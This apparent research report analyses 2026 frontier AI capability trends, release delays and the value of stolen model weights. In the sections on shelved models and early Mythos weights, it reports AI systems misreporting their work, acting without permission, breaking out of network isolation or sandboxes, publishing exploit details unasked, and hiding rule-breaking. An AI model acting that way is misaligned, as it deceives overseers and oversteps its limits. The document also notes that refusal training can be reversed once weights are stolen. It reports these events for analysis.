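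The public index provides evidence for the last of these. Epoch AI could not give Mythos Preview a regular public score at launch, but *How good is Mythos?* estimated one from the published benchmarks and Epoch AI's code. Based only on the benchmarks Epoch AI uses, the estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the industry trend. Replacing SWE-bench Verified, a flawed coding test, with the harder SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other benchmarks raised it to 161.5, or two months ahead. Under the first estimate, Mythos Preview could have been anywhere from a month behind the trend to nearly four months ahead.

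SWE-bench Verified shows how one score can mislead. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend. But OpenAI had found at least 82 of the 500 problems invalid, often because the tests rejected correct solutions. To score that high, Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of these. It may have memorised some answers during training, although Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain most of its improvement. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of computer tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%.

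The technology writer Ramez Naam also converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found a break in Anthropic's own trend but no acceleration across the industry, because Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant much. thezvi thinks it does, but prefers to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. Those models had particular weaknesses that lowered their ECI scores, and Mythos Preview presumably shares them. If it still scores well, that is a reason to expect more from later Claude models.

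thezvi attributes the gain to size. In his view, Anthropic had learned how to train a larger model usefully, so Mythos Preview benefited both from the usual passage of time and from a one-time increase in scale. Prices fit this explanation. Each token from Mythos Preview cost five times as much as one from Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Mythos Preview used 4.9 times fewer tokens and scored slightly higher, 86.9% against 83.7%, for about the same money.

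Anthropic has not confirmed that explanation. It said the gains came from human research, which could mean a method for training larger models or something else.

### How later models fit these explanations

If Anthropic's pace had increased for good, each new model should have scored further above the old trend line. Anthropic's next record came on 9 June with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic scored it at 161.3 on the AECI, 2.4 points above the best Mythos Preview snapshot. The table compares this gain with the gain each rate would have produced over the same nine weeks.

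| Assumed rate | Points a year | Expected rise | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend before Mythos Preview | 13.6 | 2.3 | 161.3 |
| Faster rate, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 163.9 |
| Faster rate, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 11.6 | 170.5 |

The score matches the old rate almost exactly. Anthropic also concluded that the old trend had shifted up once and then continued. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a model roughly on trend, though the tasks were not hard enough to establish the model's limits.

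This is good evidence against a fourfold acceleration but not against a doubling. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 runs from 157.3 to 165.4, which includes the score the intermediate rate predicts.

The size explanation also predicts that Anthropic's smaller models should stay on the old line, and for a while they did. Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on it, and thezvi took this as support for his view in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, was on the line too. Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to show whether Anthropic's researchers were working faster with the new model, but it shows that whatever improved Mythos Preview had not yet improved every Claude model.

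Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1 points and called it the first Opus model to score above the trend. The score was less than a point above that of Mythos 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the gain had depended only on size, an Opus model should not have shared it unless Anthropic had made Opus larger. More probably, Anthropic had learned to get much of the same performance from a smaller model, in which case the gain spread through its models as reasoning methods had spread through the industry. The small difference between the two scores gave no sign of a steeper slope, though Anthropic called the picture inconclusive.

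The two models had similar scores but quite different abilities. Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, and Anthropic had not deliberately trained it for cybersecurity. Anthropic also asked both models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a $10,000 budget. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 designs in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. But Opus 5 did considerably better than Mythos 5 on a harder version of the test on speeding up model training.

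The next table compares the Claude models' and their rivals' scores on the public index with Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models. *How good is Mythos?* provides the two estimates for Mythos Preview. The distances from the trend line were calculated for this report.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Public ECI | Trend line | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.2 | 157.2 | 2 months behind |
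| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 160.4 or 161.5 (estimates) | 159.5 | 1–2 months ahead |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1 month ahead |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | under 1 month ahead |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 164 | 165.2 | 1 month behind |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September | 166 | 165.3 | under 1 month ahead |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | mid-November | 174 | 168 | 5 months ahead |

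Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic gained about three months on the industry trend. That is a real jump for one company, though smaller than the five-month gain on Anthropic's own index. The difference may come from Anthropic's internal benchmarks or from noise. The industry's best score stayed close to its trend, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached the same level 16 days later. GPT-6 Astra was also on trend in September, so the public index had shown no industry-wide acceleration starting with Mythos Preview by then.

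Individual benchmarks continued to make new models look like much bigger advances than their ECI scores did. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by TechSpot, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on a test of scientific research tasks, more than double Fable 5's 24.7%. On a test of command-line coding, the score rose from 42% to 55.8%. But Fable 5.1's ECI score was only about 1.5 points higher than Fable 5's, roughly half the gain that the trend predicts for the twelve weeks between the two models.

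Fable 5.2 fits less well with a single jump in April followed by a return to the old pace. It scored about 10 points higher than Fable 5.1 less than three months later, a larger gain than Mythos Preview's estimated gain over Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's change in statistical method may explain part of the difference between the two Fable scores. By November thezvi, who had attributed the April jump to the model's size, was arguing that Anthropic's internal models were evidence of a general acceleration. Fable 5.2's score is the first public result since Mythos Preview that clearly favours that view, but Mythos Preview also looked like the start of a faster trend until Anthropic measured the next model.

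## How long finished models stay inside the company

Developers rarely publish the date they finished a model. Where usable dates exist, most waits are between six weeks and seven months, and much of that variation depends on which events are used as the start and end of the wait.

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long wait. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and launched it seven months later. The training that ended in August was pretraining, which gave OpenAI most of GPT-4's ability but probably not a finished product. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-4*, describes six months of further work to make the model more truthful, easier to steer and better at staying within its limits. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a Bing chatbot that ran on an early GPT-4, and the chatbot scolded some of its users.

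The table gives the known dates for ten models and leaves unknown dates blank. "Announcement" means the first public account of what the model could do, or of the decision to shelve it.

| Model | End of pretraining | First internal use | Announcement | Limited release | General release | Who supplied the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | | 14 March 2023 | February 2023, in Bing | 14 March 2023 | OpenAI, Microsoft |
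| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | January–April 2024, on one reading | | June 2024 | | June 2024; updated version in October | Anthropic and its chief executive |
| o1 | | | 12 September 2024 | | 12 September 2024 (o1-preview); December 2024 (full model) | OpenAI |
| o3 | | | 20 December 2024 | | 16 April 2025, in a different version | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's olympiad mathematics model | | | 19 July 2025 | | | OpenAI researchers |
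| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Successor on 9 June 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | Early September 2026 | | Early September 2026 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | | | 28 September 2026 | | Shelved | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's research mathematics model | | | October 2026 | | None by 24 November 2026 | OpenAI, press reports |
| Anthropic's "research" Claude | | | By 24 November 2026 | | None by 24 November 2026 | Press reports |

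Only one model has a date for first internal use, and only two have any date for the end of pretraining.

### How the starting date changes the answer

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had taken place 9 to 12 months earlier, which would be between late January and late April 2024. He did not specify which version he meant, or whether "training" included post-training. The original version came out in June, two to five months later, and the updated version in October, six to nine months later. Both intervals could be right if Anthropic built the two versions on the same pretrained model.

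The figure for o1 has an even less exact starting point. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get* that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when the press first reported on Q*, an OpenAI research result, to the release of o1-preview. Q* showed that a method could work but was not a finished model, so the ten months include much of the time OpenAI spent building o1. A much later starting point is METR's first access to o1-preview, which miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, puts at nine days before launch.

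OpenAI presented results from o3 in December 2024, then released a different version of the model almost four months later. Nobody outside the company knows when OpenAI finished the released version.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after first using it internally. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months. He was counting to June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, but Fable 5 is a configuration of a new model. The public waited 15 weeks for a model of Mythos Preview's class, and Mythos Preview itself has no general release date.

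| Model | Shorter count | Longer count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5–6 months, end of pretraining to Bing preview | 7 months, end of pretraining to launch |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2–5 months, "training" to June version | 6–9 months, "training" to October version |
| o1 | 9 days, METR's first access to o1-preview's launch | 10 months, first reports of Q* to o1-preview's launch |
| o3 | Unknown for the version sold | 4 months, announcement to release |
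| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 weeks, internal use to announcement | 15 weeks, internal use to successor's release |

The Sonnet dates help to settle whether the first reasoning models were a real jump. Release timing could explain all of o1's lead of about eight months only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet was finished that long before its release. If Amodei meant the June version, the gap was five months at most, which leaves at least three months of o1's lead unexplained.

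### Shelved and unreleased models

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

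OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while Zeff called it a cancellation. Zeff's description fits later events better, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. When a company skips a finished model and sells the next one, customers see two rounds of progress as a single step.

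In July 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that OpenAI would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from another unreleased model. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician has also used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem over 150 years old.

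These systems show that a company's research models can be well ahead of its products in one field. They may not be finished products, though, because they might be too expensive to run for customers or poor at ordinary work. Neither company has published enough to tell.

Mills makes the broader claim, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to sell. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. It is hard to doubt that such models exist, given the number of sources. But the article gives no scores, so "far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or much more.

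Six days later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that the pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier.

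Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. This postpones the model's completion, whereas a hold on releases keeps finished models inside the company for longer. Many headlines treated the late start as another delayed model. In the steady-progress model from earlier, starting six weeks late lengthens the interval between launches without changing how long each finished model waits for release. At 14 ECI points a year, the next step would look about 1.6 points bigger because it came later. The true effect may be smaller, because Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work in the meantime.

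A pause in testing can also hold up finished models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model broke through its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Any model awaiting safety tests would have been delayed by those eleven days.

### How little of the wait is outside testing

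Companies often cite safety testing to explain a delay, but outside testers usually get only one to three weeks. miclchen collected the testing periods stated in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The minimum waits in the table were calculated for this report, from the first dated access to the release.

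| Model | First dated outside access | Minimum wait before release | Longest stated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | about 10 weeks | about 10 weeks (inferred) |
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 15 days | 12 days |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 28 days | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 7 days | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 November 2025 | 15 days | 2 weeks |
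| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 12 days | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 21 days | 8 days |

OpenAI said outside testing of o3 lasted 15 days, while METR said three weeks. Either way, it took less than a fifth of the time between the model's announcement and its release. For o1, the 12 days of outside testing were about 4% of the ten months between the first reports of Q* and the model's release. GPT-4 is the exception, since OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022. But they worked while the company did its own post-training, so their tests may not have added any time.

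Some testers found these periods too short. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because designing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Of the nine models in the table, only GPT-4o and GPT-5 reached outsiders that long before launch. If companies followed the code for every frontier model, the shortest waits would rise to about a month.

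The access dates also set a minimum for how long a model waited before launch, because it must have existed in some form when outsiders began testing it. For ordinary launches that nobody accuses a company of delaying, these minimums range from one to ten weeks. The true waits are longer by an unknown amount, and the tested checkpoint may have differed from the model that customers received.

### Competition and the cost of waiting

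The long waits for GPT-4 and the first Claude began before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and created a mass market for chatbots. Amodei said in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had held back its first model for roughly six months just before ChatGPT. The company was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thinks Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to have OpenAI's success.

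Such a wait now does more harm to a company's competitive position. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that is three months ahead and waits four months will launch a month behind. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

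The post presents the views of Buck Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He and Anders also think competition has shortened the waits, and they doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Shlegeris tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He would be indifferent between having an employee's access to one company's private information and having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn about AI over the next 2.5 months. The company employees he asked had a similar median view, though he did not run a proper survey.

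This number reflects Shlegeris's judgment of how useful the information would be for making AI go well, not a typical release lag. He put the most weight on knowing how companies train models to be safe, followed by early knowledge of capabilities. He also hears a lot from friends at AI companies, so the same access would be worth more to someone without such contacts. Still, the estimate is evidence against the idea that employees routinely know about breakthroughs a year before everyone else.

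According to the post, the pressure could also reverse. If one company's models speed up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, it has less reason to sell its best model quickly. It can use that model to extend its lead while rivals know little about the model.

### What makes companies wait longer

Safety findings caused the clearest recent delays. GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed because of its own behaviour, and Mythos Preview because of what other people might do with its hacking skills. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, although its safety policy did not require it to. thezvi's *Claude Mythos* describes Mythos as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from the public altogether.

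A company can shorten this kind of delay by releasing a restricted version. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners. Building and testing the safeguards takes time, but the company can then start selling most of the model's abilities while withholding the most dangerous ones.

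Governments can also delay a model's launch or cause the public to lose access after it. In 2026, the US government restricted the public release of GPT-5.6 and placed export controls on Fable. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says that those controls led Anthropic to pull both the widely available Fable and the trusted-access version of Mythos.

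The same report covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the UK. Regulation, mainly data protection law, appeared to be the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. These delays rarely affected the best model at the time. Users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while the model led the ECI, but European developers could use it through Anthropic's API from the start. Regional rules therefore explain little of the time that leading models spend inside companies.

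A shortage of computing power could have a larger effect, because chips that serve customers are not available for training or research. There is little direct evidence of this. The GovAI report attributes nine cases mainly to causes other than regulation, and computing constraints are only one of several causes in that group. Its data would also miss any delay that applied everywhere at once.

Companies can also benefit from using a model before they sell it. Anthropic came to use Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models, according to a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. A company loses less by delaying a launch if it already gets some of the model's benefit internally. Nothing in the public record shows that a company has delayed a release specifically to keep a research advantage, but an outsider would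 struggle to distinguish that motive from caution.

### The dispute over delaying public release

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies building models that can do AI research should not delay public release unless the companies also slow down development and internal use. If such a model has harmful goals, or serves only a small group, it could pass this on to its successor while only the company's staff are using it. A safety check before public release would then come too late. A long delay also leaves governments and outside researchers less prepared for the next model.

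The main reason to disagree with the post is the risk of misuse. The post accepts that delay probably reduces near-term risk once a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, but argues that Mythos was not that dangerous and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. This is the weaker part of its case, because Anthropic was worried about attackers exploiting flaws in widely used software, which could do great damage well short of a global catastrophe, and its partners needed time to fix those flaws. The post also concedes that a public model helps rivals, who can use it for research or train their own models on its answers.

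An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In November, the company began a 14-day waiting period for newly trained models that advance the frontier. During that period it does not use them for research on future models, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would not delay public release. If a company launched the model during the wait, outsiders could use it before it helped to build its successor. AI Futures Notes recommends something similar.

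### How the gap can grow while the wait stays the same

The average gap between internal and public models is the rate of progress multiplied by the wait before release, so it widens when models improve faster, even if companies hold them for the same length of time. At 14 points a year, a three-month wait puts the public 3.5 points behind. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same wait puts the public 7 points behind.

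The gap between Anthropic's internal and released models may already be widening. WPXI reported that METR, after reviewing the company's internal data and interviewing staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the time between finishing and releasing a model had stayed the same, the gap on such tasks would have doubled. The public ECI showed no comparable acceleration across the industry by September, so the estimate should not be applied to every company or every kind of work.

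Restricted versions create another gap that launch dates don't show, since the public is still waiting for some of the model's abilities after launch. Fable 5, for example, reached the public on 9 June without its full abilities in biology and hacking.

### Which delays outsiders hear about

Outsiders mostly learn about models that a company later announces. If a developer finishes a model, finds it disappointing or dangerous and quietly drops it, outsiders have no dates to collect. GPT-6.1 Astra is on record because OpenAI confirmed press reports about it. Models still awaiting release are either missing from averages or counted with only their wait so far. Both problems make typical waits look shorter than they are.

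Another bias works in the opposite direction. Long delays attract attention and give executives a reason to discuss them, while a company that releases a model two weeks after finishing it has little reason to publish the dates. The delays in the first table are therefore probably longer than usual.

Estimates of how long models wait also depend on whether one counts models as they launch or looks inside a company on a given day. Suppose a developer finishes ten models and releases nine after one month and the tenth after twelve. The average wait is 2.1 months, but the tenth model accounts for 12 of the 21 total months of waiting, or 57%, so it is likely to be among the unreleased models whenever an employee talks to a reporter. Insiders can therefore describe a powerful model that has been held for a long time even if most models launch quickly.

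Companies supply nearly all the dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin in January. The best evidence for the delay is a stock-market filing of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so even this sceptical blog accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic has not published completion dates for the models it put on hold in November, so outsiders may not be able to calculate how long they were held back, even if they go on sale.

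## What a thief would gain from an unreleased checkpoint

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of a training run without paying for it. The research organisation RAND points out that the weights result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. Companies keep the weights of most leading models secret even after release, but some security analysts think unreleased models pose the greatest danger.

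Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the most capable AI systems increasingly sit inside a few companies. These systems are the first to gain skills that serve both attack and defence, in fields such as hacking and bioweapon design. They also do more and more of the research behind the next generation, so whoever holds them may pull further ahead. A frontier training run costs nearly $1 billion and needs chips that American export controls are meant to keep from rivals, which makes stealing a model more attractive than building one.

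The argument depends on when the model is stolen. A country close behind the leaders would gain little from stealing a model that has been on sale for months. To catch up, it would have to steal new models "hot off the GPU racks". The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* similarly calls the theft of internal models the real risk to American interests. Delaney and Acharya expect the problem to grow, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has less reason to sell that model to competitors.

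The argument depends on a few models holding most of the value and on much of that value disappearing on release day. The second assumption is much weaker than the first.

### What a thief could download instead

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A thief therefore gains only the stolen model's advantage over the best of these open-weight models.

Epoch AI measured that difference for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the ECI record holder was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as caught up if it beats the older record holder in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

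The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. That is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year, so six or seven months is probably a better estimate than four. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored just above GPT-5, which was by then more than eight months old.

| Models that trail | Measure | Lag behind the frontier | Period |
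|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | ECI, generous test | 4 months | January–May 2026 |
| Open-weight | ECI, strict test | 6 months | January–May 2026 |
| Chinese | ECI | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | 2023 to December 2025 |
| Open-weight | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4–5 months | Models from April and June 2026 |
| Open-weight | AISI's simulated networks | almost 7 months for the best model | Model from June 2026 |

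Epoch AI's figures for the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag largely describe the same models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two lags should therefore not be added together. Epoch AI also used a different test for the Chinese models, counting scores within one point of each other as equal.

The hacking figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, but it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, the 32-step exercise that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. AISI warned that this did not show whether open models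 would soon reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

These figures may understate the true gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones. Its calculation also leaves out the closed companies' unreleased models, the ones at issue here.

### How much value disappears on release day

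In the steady-progress model, a company freezes a model's weights and releases the model *L* months later. Suppose open-weight developers need another *M* months to match it. A thief who takes the weights *t* months after the freeze then has a better model than anyone can download for

$$\text{lead time} = L + M - t$$

A thief who steals a model right after the freeze gains a lead of *L* + *M* months, and one who steals it on release day still gains *M* months. Waiting until release therefore shortens the lead by a fraction *L*/(*L* + *M*), which is only a quarter if companies hold models for two months and open developers need six to match them.

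The table applies this to the fast developer from the earlier example, which gains 14 ECI points a year and freezes a model every four months. The larger step puts a model five months ahead of the company's own trend, as Mythos Preview was on Anthropic's index. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that this company leads the industry and that nobody else speeds up in response.

| Time of theft | Ordinary step: lead over public models | Ordinary step: time until open models match it | Mythos-sized step: lead over public models | Mythos-sized step: time until open models match it |
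|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the freeze | 4.7 points for two months | 8 months | 10.5 points for two months | 13 months |
| Just before release | 4.7 points for a few days | 6 months | 10.5 points for a few days | 11 months |
| Just after release | none | 6 months | none | 11 months |

The checkpoint's lead over public models disappears on release day, but its lead over downloadable models hardly changes. Which lead matters depends on the thief. A company that wants help with programming can subscribe once the model is on sale, so it then has little use for a stolen copy. A government that the developer refuses to serve still can't get the model legally, and neither can anyone who wants to use it without safeguards or monitoring by the developer.

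The release date matters less when the jump is bigger. Release removes only 15% of the lead over open models for the Mythos-sized step, compared with 25% for the ordinary step. A huge advance puts more of the industry's progress into one model, but that model's weights stay valuable long after launch.

The 11- and 13-month figures are probably too high, because competitors respond to a large jump. DeepSeek published a model better than o1-preview after only 130 days, although reasoning models had been many months ahead of the old trend. Mythos Preview was also only one or two months ahead of the industry on the public index. With that smaller lead, open models would match Mythos Preview seven or eight months after its release.

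### The Mythos Preview dates

| Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| 7 April | 42 | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected partners access |
| 23 April | 58 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| 9 June | 105 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |

A thief who took the model on the first day would have had it in secret for six weeks. The model's lead over public models in overall ability lasted about eight weeks, until GPT-5.5 Pro, whose ECI score is slightly above both estimates for Mythos Preview.

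A thief's lead over open models would have lasted much longer than the six weeks the model was secret. If open models trail the ECI trend by six months, one should reach Mythos Preview's estimated score around November 2026, almost nine months after 24 February.

Even Fable 5 did not close the gap between a thief's access to hacking capabilities and the public's, because its safeguards block high-risk cyber tasks. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June that free models had already closed the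 gap with the frontier. A thief who took the unreleased checkpoint in February would have had it for 142 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

But the February model differed from the one Anthropic announced in April. Outsiders tested an early checkpoint, which Epoch AI rated about level with GPT-5.5 in hacking. If the February weights resembled that checkpoint, their lead in hacking over public models also ended after 58 days. A thief who waited until early April would have got a model much better at hacking, but would have had almost no time to use it in secret.

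The correction is smaller for other skills. Anthropic ran its slower biology tests on an earlier snapshot after automated tests showed that the snapshot's dangerous capabilities were comparable to the final model's. Outside testers also gave an early snapshot an unpublished machine-learning problem that contained five key insights. The snapshot found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four on a simplified version of the task. The test favoured the model because the problem was unusually easy to check, but the result suggests that much of the gain in research ability was already present in the early snapshot.

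The early weights also had faults that Anthropic later reduced through training. In one test, an internal version broke out of a restricted computer environment, as the tester had asked, but then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. A thief running a stolen model in secret would have good reason to worry about both behaviors.

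### Released weights are valuable too

The most damaging objection to Delaney and Acharya's argument is that a closed company's customers receive only a model's answers, while the company keeps the weights. If a company finishes a model every four months, releases each one two months later, and open-weight models catch up six months after release, it has on average two models better than any open-weight model. On average, it has already released three-quarters of these. A security plan that protected only unreleased checkpoints would miss most of the valuable weights.

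Restricted versions strengthen this objection. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a thief who copies the model behind the public product also gets the one that Anthropic gives only to trusted partners. The public release therefore doesn't reduce what a thief would gain from the most dangerous capabilities.

The best reply is that some skills can do harm within weeks. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the time before release as an "adaptation buffer", during which security firms could use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. AISI similarly treats the delay before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders. A theft takes that time away. Anthropic's partners began defensive work with Mythos Preview in April, so a thief who had the model in March could have looked for the same flaws before they started.

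One of Anthropic's tests shows why a thief might need only a few weeks' lead to do harm. Anthropic asked Claude models to write working attacks from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the underlying bugs, and did so unreliably, while Mythos Preview could exploit four. Mozilla had already fixed the bugs in the next version of Firefox, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, so this was easier than a real attack. But people who have not installed an update are still exposed to the flaws it fixes, so an attacker with such a model could harm them without a lead of many months.

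A thief can also use the stolen weights to look for ways around the public version's safeguards without the developer seeing the attempts. This works after release too, but a thief who starts before launch may already know some of the public version's weaknesses on the day it comes out.

AISI says that anyone who holds a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists this kind of misuse among the main reasons for a theft. For a skilled thief, the ordinary version of a model is therefore nearly as dangerous a tool as a "helpful only" version.

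### Whether fast progress makes theft pointless

If a better model comes out every few weeks, a stolen one is soon outdated. Frequent launches also make each step smaller, so a thief is less likely to find a model far ahead of everything else.

More frequent launches do not reduce the average gap between internal and public models, which depends only on the rate of progress and the wait before release. If the company that launches every four months switched to every two, its steps would shrink from 4.7 points to 2.3. But with the same two-month wait, it would have an unreleased model all the time instead of half the time. A thief arriving on a random day would find an average lead of 2.3 points in both cases. Shortening the wait does reduce that lead.

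How quickly a stolen copy loses its value also depends on its use. A programmer will want a newer model within months, but if a thief uses the copy to break into an important system or steal designs, the damage remains after the model becomes obsolete.

### Turning weights into a working system

The earlier an unfinished checkpoint is, the more training it still needs. This protects models well against criminals, who rarely have the staff or the chips, but less well against a country with its own frontier developers. DeepSeek published its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, 25 days later. Work on R1 may have started before V3 came out, so a developer new to the model might well take longer. But an experienced developer can evidently turn a base model into a reasoning model without repeating the most expensive part of training.

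Delaney and Acharya treat export controls mainly as a motive for theft, since they make it harder to build a comparable model. But the controls also limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, because running it takes scarce chips. Tokens from Mythos Preview cost five times as much as those from Opus 4.6, and its results in hacking tests were still improving when testers reached their token limit. A thief with few chips would get worse hacking results than Anthropic published.

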